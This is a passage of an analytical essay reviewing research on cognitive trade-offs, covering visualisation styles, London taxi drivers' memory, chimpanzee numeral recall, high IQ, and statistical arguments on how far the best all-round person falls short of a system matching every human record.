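The psychologists considered two explanations. Artists and scientists might gradually diverge because they exercise the kind of visualisation their profession uses and neglect the other. Or there might be a bottleneck early in life, because both kinds need visual attention, which has a limited capacity. A child slightly predisposed towards spatial processing may habitually attend to where things are and neglect what they look like, so the object pathway gets less use and develops less. The psychologists favoured the bottleneck because the youngest children, who had not yet had specialised training, already showed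 the pattern, and because the gap between the two scores did not change significantly with age.

The evidence on age is weaker than it seems. For the effect of age on the gap, the psychologists report an F of 2.47 with 3 and 266 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p of about 0.06. They give p = 0.63, which would mean almost no sign of an effect, but this is probably a misprint for a result that narrowly missed significance. They also tested different people at each age, so they could not observe whether anyone's gap grew with training.

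### What sorting people by profession does to the scores

If object and spatial visualisation traded off in people generally, we might expect the two scores to correlate negatively. The psychologists gave the correlations in a footnote:

| Sample | Everyone | Without humanities specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | −0.17 (p = 0.17) | −0.42 (p = 0.003) |
| Children and students | −0.10 (p = 0.06) | −0.20 (p = 0.002) |

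The correlations are clearly negative only when the humanities specialists are left out. These specialists had significantly lower combined scores than the scientists and artists, so leaving them out removes many of the people who were weak at both kinds of visualisation. This selection effect pushes the correlation downwards. The figure of −0.42 describes people in visual professions, and someone poor at both kinds is unlikely to become a painter or an architect.

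The psychologists anticipated this objection, arguing that correlations cannot fully capture a trade-off that runs in different directions in different groups. They relied instead on the finding that no group was above average in both spatial and object visualisation. But sorting people into professions can produce the same pattern without any trade-off. Suppose that the two abilities are unrelated across the population, and that everyone whose spatial ability is stronger becomes a scientist while everyone else becomes an artist. If scores are normally distributed, the scientists will average 0.56 SD above the mean in spatial visualisation and 0.56 SD below it in object visualisation. The artists will show the reverse, so neither group will be above average in both. Even if the abilities correlated at +0.3, each group would still average 0.47 SD above the mean in one and 0.47 SD below it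 in the other.

The same sorting could explain why the pattern appeared in children as young as 10. They had not been trained, but their schools had admitted them through competitive exams and portfolios, and the psychologists grouped them by the field they were gifted in.

"Below average" here also means below the mean of a sample that includes many scientists. If artists and humanities specialists had ordinary spatial ability and scientists were 1 SD better, the mean of a sample with equal numbers of each would be a third of an SD above ordinary, and artists with ordinary ability would score below average. The humanities specialists did score significantly below the mean on the spatial tests in four of the five age groups, even though they did not have exceptional object visualisation.

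The scientists' weakness in object visualisation is harder to dismiss in this way, because the humanities specialists were not significantly below average on it. But two of the three object measures for children and students were self-ratings. A physicist who calls her mental images faint may be less able to form them, or she may use a stricter standard. The architects' results also fit the theory poorly, though there were only ten of them. They were well above average in spatial visualisation and average in object visualisation, which suggests that a person can be strong in one without being weak in the other.

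Two other studies, both from 1984, reported correlations between −0.30 and −0.44 for similar pairs of abilities. In a later sample of 162 volunteers at Harvard and Rutgers universities, the correlation between paper folding and the vividness of images was only −0.14. *Spatial and Object Visualization Cognitive Styles* reported a correlation of −0.05 between preferences for the two kinds of visualisation among 3,839 people who answered an online questionnaire. One preference therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variance in the other.

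That questionnaire measured people's preferences, which may differ from their abilities, but the two were related to some extent. In a subsample of 196 who also took laboratory tests, people who preferred spatial visualisation did better at mental rotation and at finding their way through a virtual maze, while those who preferred object visualisation did better at a difficult picture-recognition test. A trade-off could still exist even with a correlation near zero, but showing one would take an experiment that trains one kind of visualisation and measures the effect on the other.

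Different spatial skills are positively correlated. Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, gave 16 spatial tests to 2,660 twins aged 19–22. Six tests involved finding one's way in a virtual environment, and ten involved smaller tasks such as rotating shapes or assembling patterns. (They call the smaller tasks "object-based", but these tasks do not measure object visualisation in the sense used above.) Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.17 to 0.56. In the general population, then, good navigators tend to be somewhat better than average at other spatial tasks, which makes the results from London taxi drivers surprising.

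### London taxi drivers

London taxi drivers must memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest to get a full licence. Learning "the Knowledge", as drivers call it, usually takes three or four years. The neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues at University College London studied what this does to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for navigation and forming new memories.

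*London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006) compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who have similar driving experience and stress but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. This difference was larger in those who had driven taxis for longer, but there was no such link with experience among bus drivers. The taxi drivers were also worse at learning new visual and spatial information.

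Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, tested this more thoroughly in 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age and estimated IQ. In one test, the men copied a complicated line drawing, the Rey figure, and redrew it from memory half an hour later. Another test used a similar drawing, the Taylor figure. In a third, the men learned the positions of 16 objects on a board.

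| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging distances between London landmarks (out of 10) | 8.90 | 7.70 |
| Recognising London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.10 | 37.60 |
| Redrawing the Rey figure from memory (out of 36) | 19.72 | 24.85 |
| Redrawing the Taylor figure from memory (out of 36) | 19.35 | 22.35 |
| Attempts needed to learn the objects' positions | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| Objects placed correctly after half an hour (out of 16) | 9.40 | 10.85 |
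| Recalling word pairs after a delay (scaled score) | 10.75 | 12.10 |

All these differences were significant except the one for the Taylor figure. The taxi drivers' weakness was fairly specific. They copied both figures almost perfectly and did about as well as the other men at remembering stories, recognising faces and holding numbers in mind, but they had trouble forming new associations, such as which object goes where. Woollett and Maguire think the word pairs belong in this category because the words are easy to picture.

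The taxi drivers were significantly worse on five of the 22 memory measures, where we would expect about one significant difference by chance. Some of those five came from the same task, so they are not independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The difference on the Rey figure was nearly 1 SD.

Woollett and Maguire suggest that the smaller front part of the taxi drivers' hippocampus may be less efficient at forming associations, or that their mental map of London may leave less room for new information. Their own data give little support to either idea, because the drivers' scores on the tests where they did worse were unrelated to the size of any part of the hippocampus or to how long they had been driving. Hippocampal volume may also be a poor guide to what a person can remember. Clark, Monk and colleagues (2020) scanned 217 people without unusual navigational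 expertise and found little evidence that hippocampal volume affected their navigation or their memory for events in their own lives (*Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*).

A comparison of working taxi drivers with other men also can't show whether the drivers' poorer memory for drawings came before or after they took up the job. Men with a poor memory for drawings might, for some unknown reason, be more likely to become taxi drivers.

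### Before and after the Knowledge

The follow-up study largely removes this objection. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, tested 79 trainees at the start of their training and 31 men who were not training. Three or four years later, they retested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 comparison men.

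At the start, the three groups did not differ significantly in IQ, memory or brain structure. By the end, the back of the hippocampus had grown in every trainee who qualified, but had not grown significantly in the other two groups. Qualified trainees were now better than the comparison men at judging distances between landmarks, but worse at redrawing the Taylor figure from memory (p = 0.01). Trainees who failed to qualify had also become better at judging distances, but were not significantly worse than the comparison men at redrawing the figure. They had trained for about 17 hours a week, compared with 35 for those who qualified.

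This is the best evidence in the literature on taxi drivers that an exceptional ability comes with a weakness in another, because the groups started out alike and the disadvantage appeared after the training. But only one of nine memory measures showed it. If there were no real differences, at least one of nine independent tests would still produce a result as strong as the overall difference on the Taylor figure (p = 0.015) about one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the earlier studies had already found that taxi drivers were bad at remembering this kind of drawing.

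It is a little odd, however, that the disadvantage in 2011 appeared on the Taylor figure. In 2009, taxi drivers were not significantly worse on that figure, and Woollett and Maguire suggested this was because people can remember it partly in words. The simplest explanation is that taxi drivers are somewhat worse at remembering both figures. Their disadvantage on the Taylor figure in 2009 was about half an SD, and a study with 20 men in each group will often miss a difference of that size.

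The brain scans fit the idea of a trade-off less well. The front of the hippocampus did not shrink during training, although the men's memory for the figure had apparently already worsened. Woollett and Maguire suggest that it may shrink later, in response to growth at the back. If so, the shrinkage can't have caused the memory problem in newly qualified drivers, unless it began with changes too small for the scanner to detect. They also mention that retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern in brain and memory, which suggests the effects may reverse when people stop using the Knowledge.

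Nobody assigned trainees to qualify or fail, so something else about the men who qualified could have affected their memory. They had studied 35 hours a week for more than three years, which would leave most people less time for other activities that exercise the memory. The memory deficit might come from lost practice rather than limited space in the hippocampus.

### Is the cost a lack of room?

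Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, showed 20 London taxi drivers and 18 other men a film of two overlapping walks through Blackrock, a town near Dublin that none of them knew. After seeing it four times, the taxi drivers were better than the other men at working out routes and drawing a map of the town. If their mental map of London filled up storage that other spatial memories need, they should have had trouble learning any new town.

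The taxi drivers then saw photographs of a walk through London in which some streets were really in Bath. The researchers told them that part of the area had been rebuilt after buildings collapsed. The drivers learned this altered London significantly less well than they had learned Blackrock. The two tasks differed in other ways, since one used film and the other photographs, and the other men did not know London well enough to take the second test for comparison. But the results suggest that old knowledge interferes with new knowledge that contradicts it. Similarly, someone who has used the same kitchen for twenty years may have more trouble after the cupboards are rearranged than a visitor who never learned where anything was.

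This kind of interference would not explain why taxi drivers are worse at remembering a line drawing, but it shows that their disadvantage is narrower than a general difficulty with learning new spatial layouts.

Orienteers, like taxi drivers, navigate a great deal. *Orienteering combines vigorous-intensity exercise with navigation to improve human cognition* describes earlier research in which expert orienteers aged 18–87 reported better spatial memory than other people and no worse memory for events. The researchers suggest that physical exercise may prevent the trade-off. A simpler possibility is that orienteering involves no trade-off, because orienteers learn to read unfamiliar ground and don't have to memorise 25,000 streets. The evidence is also weaker than that from taxi drivers because the orienteers reported on their own memory, and people might well not notice in daily life the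 difficulties that taxi drivers have with line drawings and object positions.

### Extraordinary memory and savants

Some people can remember events from decades ago in extraordinary detail, an ability psychologists call highly superior autobiographical memory. Clark and colleagues recount that one person with this ability had an unusually large back part of the hippocampus. But studies of groups of such people, and of competitors in the World Memory Championships, found no differences in hippocampal volume from ordinary people. Such memory could still come with a weakness in another ability, but these results remove one reason to expect it, which is that the hippocampus might be rearranged as it is in London taxi drivers.

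Competitors in memory championships are a useful comparison with taxi drivers because both groups have trained their memory to do something most people can't. The competitors mostly memorise material for a short time and then discard it, whereas a taxi driver must remember the map of London for a whole career. If taxi drivers do lose some ability to form new associations, the loss may depend on how much a person has to retain permanently rather than on how exceptional the skill is. Testing both groups on the same line drawings and object positions would help to show whether this is right.

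Savants are a more dramatic possible example of a trade-off. A savant is someone with a developmental disability or brain injury who has one outstanding skill, such as calculating the weekday of any date. We call people savants only if they have both the disability and the skill, so any group of savants will combine a great strength with great weaknesses, whether or not there is a trade-off. Most people who have either a severe disability or an outstanding skill don't have the other.

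A fairer test would compare savants with people who have the same condition at the same severity but no special skill. If the disability is a trade-off for the skill, the savants should be worse than the others at something else. Even then, the difference could come from lost practice, because a child who spends thousands of hours on calendars has less time to practise conversation. A good test would therefore also follow children from before the skill appeared, as the taxi-driver study did with adults.

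### Did humans give up visual memory for language?

A trade-off might also have happened during evolution, so that a whole species is weaker in one ability because it is stronger in another. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that young chimpanzees could remember briefly displayed numerals better than human adults. They tested six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring. In the hardest version of the task, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. None of the nine people who tried the task came close to the accuracy of the best chimpanzee, a young male called Ayumu.

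According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, the Japanese primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa, one of the two researchers, speculated that humans had lost this sharp visual memory in an evolutionary trade-off for higher abilities such as language. He argued that chimpanzees need it more because they must take in at a glance where the ripe fruit is and where the powerful males are sitting.

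But the comparison was unfair, because Ayumu had practised over many sessions and the people had not practised. The chimpanzees were also tested on 500 trials, and the people on only 50. Other researchers later gave two people extensive practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu on five numerals. In a separate experiment, two university students substantially outperformed him after practising. These four people show that a human brain can do the task, though they are far too few to estimate how good humans are on average.

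The ability is not typical of all chimpanzees either. According to Discover, Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the human students, even though she was the first chimpanzee to learn to use Arabic numerals.

Some chimpanzee results remain impressive. Matsuzawa reported in 2009 that chimpanzees could get eight numerals right 80% of the time after seeing them for 210 milliseconds. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 700 milliseconds to respond in a task with four numerals, while people took between about 1,000 and 1,500. Two other chimpanzees showed a pattern more like the people's. The people were again new to the task, so the speed difference may also shrink with practice. Researchers would need to train people for as long as the chimpanzees and test both on the hardest versions to establish a real difference between the species.

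In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), the computer scientist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer suggests that the narrow limits of human working memory may have pushed our ancestors to develop language and other tools for thinking. In this version of Matsuzawa's idea, language compensated for a memory that was already poor, whereas in Matsuzawa's 2007 version it replaced a good one. Oudeyer also says that people cannot do the numeral task at all, but experiments in which people practiced it contradict this.

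Even a confirmed chimpanzee advantage in visual memory would not show that humans lost an ability. The common ancestor may have had an ordinary visual memory that improved in chimpanzees after the lineages separated. If gorillas, orangutans and other primates all share the advantage, humans probably lost it, though perhaps for a reason other than language. And if people can learn the skill with a few weeks of practice and still speak as well as before, language does not prevent a human brain from having it.

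### Does high general ability have a cost?

People with high general ability might also have disadvantages in areas that mental tests don't cover, such as health or relationships. Many people believe that intelligence stops being useful, or becomes harmful, above an IQ of about 120. About 9% of people score above 120 on the usual scale (mean 100, SD 15).

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* found no level of cognitive ability beyond which more of it became a disadvantage. The paper used data on 48,558 people from four representative groups in the United States and Britain. Researchers had measured their ability in youth and followed them into later life. Higher ability went with better results on most measures of education, work, health and social life, and was practically unrelated to the rest. The relations were close to straight lines. Allowing them to curve, as they would if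 high ability stopped helping or became harmful, explained on average only another 0.1% of the variance. The few larger curves did not recur consistently across the groups or over time.

*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review that includes ten studies on general intelligence and objective measures of success, concludes that people with high IQs on average have higher incomes, do better at work and live longer. Intelligence may not cause all of these advantages, since wealthier families may give their children both better schooling and better health care. But if high general ability came with a large hidden disadvantage, we would expect to see it in at least some of these outcomes.

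The results are weaker evidence about the very top of the range. If IQ is normally distributed, a sample of 48,558 contains about 1,100 people above 130 but only about 66 above 145, so a trade-off confined to the most exceptional people could easily go unnoticed. A person who is brilliant at one thing and ordinary at everything else may have an unremarkable overall score. Research on general ability would count that person as average, so it cannot show whether the exceptional ability weakened any others.

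## How far does the best all-round person fall short of the best at everything?

Even if no ability ever weakened another, the person with the best memory in the world would probably not be the best at reasoning. Mental tasks correlate at about 0.41 on average, which is low enough for different people to come first in different abilities. A system that equalled the best human score on every ability in a list would therefore have a higher total than any person, even though it would not beat the best person on any single ability. The size of its lead would depend mainly on how strongly the abilities correlate.

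### Why different people come first

In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis notes that the tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but not the best, and that the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest. A hidden trade-off might explain some such cases, for example if very tall basketball players are less agile. Lewis guesses that these trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every case, because the pattern appears almost everywhere that two things correlate imperfectly.

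His first explanation is geometric. If we plot each person as a point, with one ability along the bottom and another up the side, the points form a tilted oval. An oval has no sharp corner at the top right, so the person best at the first ability (the rightmost point) is not the person best at the second (the highest point).

The number of people at each level of ability also matters. In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated, so neither comes at the expense of the other. If 10 people are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are at 3 SD. None of the 10 is likely to be even 2 SD above the mean in conscientiousness, but several of the 500 will be, and they will be richer than a typical member of the 10.

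In the geometric version, the two abilities are arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation. Moving some distance along one arrow moves you that distance times the cosine along the other. At a correlation of 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, and people 4 SD above the mean in one ability average 2 SD above it in the other. (Lewis calls the cosine "R-square", but it is r, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance rather than the half he states.) At a correlation of 0.41, someone 6.3 SD above the mean in one ability, roughly the best of 8 billion people, can expect to be about 2.6 SD above it in another. That is better than 99.5% of people, but about 40 million people would still be better.

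The chance that one person is best at both abilities falls as the population grows. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation between the abilities must be about 0.78 for this chance to reach 50% in a group of 10 people, and about 0.91 in a group of 100. If scores are normally distributed, the chance for n people is higher than the 1/n expected for unrelated abilities, although the page says it approaches 1/n. For a correlation of 0.41 and 8 billion people, we estimate the chance at about 1 in 40,000, rather than 1 in 8 billion.

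### When the extremes stay together

This reasoning can fail if success in one field helps to cause success in another. A champion athlete may get film roles because he is already famous, and later win an election because he is a film star. Multiplying the odds of each success as if they were independent would wrongly make such a career look almost impossible.

The same people can also be at the top of two abilities without any such chain of events. Suppose that each ability is the sum of a shared part and a separate part. If all the parts follow the normal curve, people at the extreme of one ability usually have a lot of both its parts, and only the shared part helps them with the other ability. But if the shared part takes extreme values much more often than the normal curve allows, nearly everyone at the top of one ability will be there because of it, and will be near the top of the other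 too. If instead the separate parts take extreme values that often, the overlap between the top people in each ability shrinks even faster toward the extremes than it does under the normal curve.

Both mechanisms are plausible for careers but less convincing for abilities. Even for careers, the famous examples are weak evidence because people pick them out afterwards. Being famous doesn't make anyone better at mentally rotating shapes, though reading well probably helps with vocabulary and general knowledge. Nobody has measured enough people at the extremes to know whether general ability has a heavy tail.

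### High on three traits at once

*The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) estimates how many people score high on all three of intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Gignac simulated 20 million people with normally distributed scores, using correlations from earlier research. In that research, intelligence was almost unrelated to conscientiousness (−0.03) and emotional stability (0.07), while those two traits correlated at 0.42.

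| Minimum score on all three traits | People per million |
|---|---|
| Mean | 162,733 |
| +1 SD | 9,366 |
| +2 SD | 85 |
| +3 SD | 0.05 (one person in 20 million) |

If the traits were unrelated, about 12 people per million would exceed 2 SD on all three, so the correlations raise the number sevenfold. The last row is very uncertain because it is based on a single simulated person. Gignac's confidence interval corresponds to between about 20 and 2,300 such people worldwide.

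Only one of these traits is a cognitive ability, so the figure of 85 per million is a poor guide to how common mental all-rounders are. If three abilities all correlated at 0.41, roughly 800 people per million would be more than 2 SD above the mean on all three. With ten such abilities, the number would fall to about 12 per million, or nearly 100,000 people worldwide. Being very good at all of them is rare, but much less rare than it would be if the abilities were uncorrelated.

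### Adding up the records

The calculation that follows is our own arithmetic and not a published estimate. Suppose that k abilities each have an SD of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is then k + k(k − 1)r. A record-matching system that scores m on every ability has a sum of km. Dividing this by the SD of the sum gives its position among human totals:

position on the total = m × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

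Psychologists who score intelligence tests know this effect. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average*, explains why someone who averages 70 on seven tests (2 SD below the mean) could have a combined score of around 55 (3 SD below). The tests in his example correlate at about 0.35. Doing badly on all seven tests is much rarer than doing badly on one, so the combined score has to be more extreme. The same holds for high scores.

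We use 6.3 for m. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 6.45 as the expected best of 10 billion people, which implies about 6.4 for 8 billion, so 6.3 is slightly conservative. With ten abilities and a correlation of 0.41, the square root is 1.46 and the record-matching system is 9.2 SD above the mean on the total. Using 6.4 would raise that to 9.3. Counting all of the roughly 120 billion people who have ever lived would raise m only to about 6.8 and the total to 9.9.

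The best all-round person has the highest total score among 8 billion people, which is 6.3 SD above the mean. Dividing by 1.46 gives an average of 4.3 SD on each ability, and more than 60,000 people would exceed that on any given ability. The person's ten scores would vary around this average. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 3.08 SD as the average gap between the highest and lowest of ten unrelated scores, and allowing for the correlation between abilities reduces the gap to about 2.4 SD. The person would therefore typically range from about 3.1 SD on their weakest ability to 5.5 SD on their strongest, and around 150 people would be better even at the strongest.

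The record-matching system's multiplier grows more slowly as abilities are added. It is 1.19 with two abilities, 1.46 with ten, and 1.55 with 80, about as many as the main lists of narrow abilities contain. It never exceeds 1/√r, which is 1.56. Over a long list, a person's particular strengths and weaknesses cancel out, and the average reflects only what the abilities share. With these correlations, that shared part has an SD of 0.64 (the square root of 0.41), so an average of 6.3 is 9.8 SDs above the mean.

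If the abilities were unrelated, the multiplier would be √k, which has no upper limit. With ten abilities, the record-matching system's combined score would be nearly 20 SD above the mean, while the best all-round person would average only 2 SD above the mean on each ability. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one person would hold every record, and combining them would add nothing. The positive manifold therefore limits what combination alone can add. This limit would not apply to a system that exceeded human records on single abilities.

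The formula also works when the correlations are unequal, because the variance of a sum depends only on their average. In the Olympic decathlon, for example, *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) reports correlations between events ranging from −0.28 to 0.83, with a mean of 0.42, in results for 415 athletes. A decathlete who was the same number of SDs above the mean in all ten events would therefore be 1.45 times that number of SDs above the mean on the total, almost the same multiplier as for ten mental abilities. The choice of tests does affect the multiplier. If seven of the ten tests measured vocabulary, the average correlation would be higher and the multiplier lower.

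The share of variance that the first principal component explains gives a rough check on the multiplier. For equally correlated tests, the multiplier is one divided by the square root of that share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a typical range of 40–60% for human test batteries, so the multiplier would be between 1.29 and 1.58, and the record-matching system would be between 8.1 and 10 SD above the mean.

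### Do abilities correlate less among able people?

The calculation uses the same correlation between tests for everybody. In 1927 Spearman proposed that tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, an idea psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, able people have more uneven profiles, and the best all-round person will fall further short of the records than calculated.

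The evidence for the law is mixed. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies spanning 100 years and found support for it overall. But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, note that only slightly more than half of those studies directly confirm it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not significant.

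There are several ways to get this pattern without the law being true:

- If a test has too many easy questions, able people's scores bunch together near the top. Korneev and colleagues simulated this, as well as a sample with too many able people, and a modern statistical method could not clearly distinguish either from a real effect.
- Someone who is ill, unmotivated or struggling with the language may do badly on every test, which strengthens the correlations at the bottom. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that this can mimic the law.
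- Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”*, complain that supporting studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else. A difference between those groups doesn't tell us much about the top of the range.

The law may well be true on average, but the effect looks small. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin describe a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first component of seven other tests explained 36.2% of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. If the seven tests were equally correlated with each other, the correlations would be 0.26 for the high scorers and 0.34 for the low scorers. Dividing a sample by ability weakens the correlations in both halves, so 0.26 is a deliberately low figure to use for able people.

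Measurement error has the opposite effect, because luck on the day makes test scores correlate less than the abilities behind them. If 70% of the variance in each test's scores reflects real differences in ability, a correlation of 0.41 between tests implies a correlation of about 0.59 between the abilities. The table shows the results for ten abilities with m fixed at 6.3.

| Correlation | Record-matching system's total | Best person's average on each ability | Highest possible multiplier |
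|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 SD | 2.0 SD | No limit |
| 0.26 | 10.9 SD | 3.6 SD | 1.96 |
| 0.41 | 9.2 SD | 4.3 SD | 1.56 |
| 0.59 | 7.9 SD | 5.0 SD | 1.30 |

The row for 0.26 describes a population in which everyone's abilities correlate that weakly. If only able people's abilities did, the SD of the total would hardly change, because most people are near average. The record-matching system would stay at about 9.2 SD and the best all-round person would fall below 6.3 SD, so the gap would still widen.

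Some psychologists have expected a much bigger change at the very top. According to *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026), Arthur Jensen, a leading researcher on general ability, believed that g breaks down altogether at around 4 SD above the mean. The best all-round person would average about that level, but only one person in 30,000 reaches it on a given ability, so the claim is very hard to test.

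### Scores that nobody has measured

The weakest assumption is that scores follow a normal curve. Test publishers base their norms on samples of a few thousand people. For example, Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, used 4,470 schoolchildren from the norming sample for one edition of a major American test. The best of 4,470 people should be about 3.6 SD above the mean. Any score above that is extrapolated from the normal curve, and 6.3 SD is far above it.

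Real distributions can have much heavier tails than the normal curve. Gignac gives the average height of American men as 175.7 cm with an SD of 7.5 cm, so on a normal curve the tallest of 8 billion such men would be about 223 cm. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm, nearly 13 SD above that average, because a pituitary disorder kept him growing. A rare gene or unusual training might produce similar outliers in some mental abilities. Such outliers would raise the human records but wouldn't necessarily help any one person hold several of them.

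An SD also doesn't represent a fixed amount of achievement. Schneider points out that a metre is the same length whatever we measure, while the SD depends on the test and the people who take it. A man 9.2 SD above the mean in height would be only about 10% taller than a man 6.3 SD above it. For a mental ability, the same difference might mean remembering a few more digits or solving problems that nobody else can. Korneev and colleagues add that researchers rarely give serious reasons to think equal differences in test scores represent equal differences in ability. If we stretched the scale at the top, every record-holder would keep the record, but the record-matching system's lead on the total would change.

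A machine that equalled the best person on each of the ten abilities would still have the highest total, because no person would beat it on any ability and probably nobody would match it on all ten. But ten record-holders, each taking the test they are best at, would tie with it. It could outperform that group only on work that needs several of those abilities at once and is hard to divide among people.

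## Why would a mind have to give up one ability to gain another, and do the reasons bind a machine?

If improving some abilities necessarily weakened others, nobody could build a system that equalled the best person at all of them. Test scores can't rule this out, because two abilities can be positively correlated across people even if improving one weakens the other within each person. Researchers have therefore also asked what would cause such trade-offs. Some proposed causes apply to any system of finite size, while others come from human limits on skull size, metabolism and lifespan.

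### Four properties that compete

*Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) describes trade-offs in terms of four properties, which it applies to both animals and machines. Performance is how well a system produces the intended result. Efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it uses. Robustness is how well its performance holds up against damage, noise and other disturbances. Flexibility is how well its performance holds up over a wide range of inputs, including new ones. Del Giudice and Crespi argue that improving one property typically makes a system worse in other ways.

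The best-known example is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In many models of decision-making, a person collects noisy evidence over time, and more evidence gives a better answer. Suppose someone has to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. Each glance gives the right answer 60% of the time, errors on different glances are independent, and the person goes with the majority. Nine glances give 73% accuracy, 25 give 85% and 101 give 98%.

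Comparing people can also hide this trade-off. Someone whose single glances are right 70% of the time would reach 90% accuracy after nine glances, making them both faster and more accurate than the first person after 25. A machine could avoid the delay by using 25 cameras at once, but only if the cameras make independent errors. If the dots are too faint or too few to show a clear direction, all 25 cameras will record the same ambiguous picture.

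A specialist insect that feeds on one plant has to recognise only that plant, while a generalist that feeds on three has to recognise them all. Suppose an insect's nervous system can handle nine cues, such as smells and leaf shapes, each of which is right 60% of the time. A specialist that uses all nine for its one plant will be right 73% of the time. A generalist that needs three different cues for each plant will be right only 65% of the time. The generalist could catch up if its nervous system handled 27 cues, or if it relied on cues that work for all three plants, since it wouldn't have to divide those among the plants.

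Studies of real animals, mainly insects, have often found the specialist advantage that this reasoning predicts, though Del Giudice and Crespi caution that the evidence is not clear-cut. They also mention early evidence that species living in a wider range of conditions tend to have larger and more complex brains, as we would expect if evolution sometimes produces flexibility by adding brain tissue.

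Stability and flexibility conflict because a system cannot immediately tell a real change in the world from noise. A simple system can track a quantity by moving its estimate a fraction a of the way towards each new noisy reading. While the quantity stays constant, the standard deviation of the estimate is √[a/(2 − a)] times that of a single reading. If the quantity suddenly changes, a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of the gap between it and the estimate remains after n readings. When a is 0.1, the estimate has 23% of the noise of a single reading but takes 22 readings to close 90% of the gap. When a is 0.5, it takes four readings but has 58% of the noise.

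A more elaborate system could run both versions and switch to the quick one when the readings seem to have shifted. This would often beat either version alone. But one odd reading may be noise or the start of a change, and more computing can't settle which until more readings arrive. In people, the conflict appears as a choice between sticking to a task and staying open to interruption. Del Giudice and Crespi cite evidence that the brain chemical dopamine helps regulate this choice, with activity at the front of the brain favouring persistence and activity in the deeper striatum favouring flexibility.

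Engineers have proved that in some feedback systems, each gain in steadiness against slow disturbances brings an equal loss against fast ones. For example, a thermostat that is extremely good at cancelling slow temperature changes, such as those between night and day, will overreact to fast ones, such as another heater switching on and off every few minutes. One biologist has speculated that something similar holds for living things in general, but Del Giudice and Crespi note that researchers have not yet explored the idea thoroughly.

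In many other cases, using more of some other resource eases the conflict between two properties. A statistical model with many adjustable parts can capture complicated patterns, but it also picks up accidents in the data. A simple model avoids the accidents but misses some of the patterns. Averaging the predictions of many complicated models cancels out much of the effect of the accidents, so the combination largely avoids both problems. This takes more time, memory and computation, which a computer can usually get more easily than a brain can.

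The four properties alone do not predict a trade-off between two abilities such as mathematics and vocabulary. Del Giudice and Crespi limit their framework to single systems with a fairly well-defined function, so it does not directly cover competition between systems that do different jobs, such as understanding physical objects and understanding people.

### Why evolution has not already made people cleverer

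In 2011, two psychologists at the University of Basel asked why evolution had not already improved memory or attention if a drug can do so. They argued that natural selection had balanced each ability against other things, and offered two kinds of evidence.

One is that performance often follows an inverted U as the dose of a drug rises, improving at first and then getting worse. They explained this with a model of attention. Suppose that a person works on a problem for t seconds before moving to another, that each move takes 5 seconds, and that the payoff from one problem is 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off. The average payoff per second is

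(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is 0.075 if the person moves on after 1 second, peaks at 0.104 if they move on after about 2.9 seconds, and falls to 0.067 if they move on after 10. A drug that lengthens attention will therefore help someone who gives up too soon and harm someone who already moves on at the best time.

The model fits a study in which modafinil, a drug that increases alertness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another study, amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association task and made high scorers worse. But if researchers group people by how well they did without the drug, some of the low scorers will simply have had a bad day and would have improved anyway. Even if the results are right, they show that people can concentrate on one thing for too long, which would also be true of a machine, and not that gaining one ability requires losing another.

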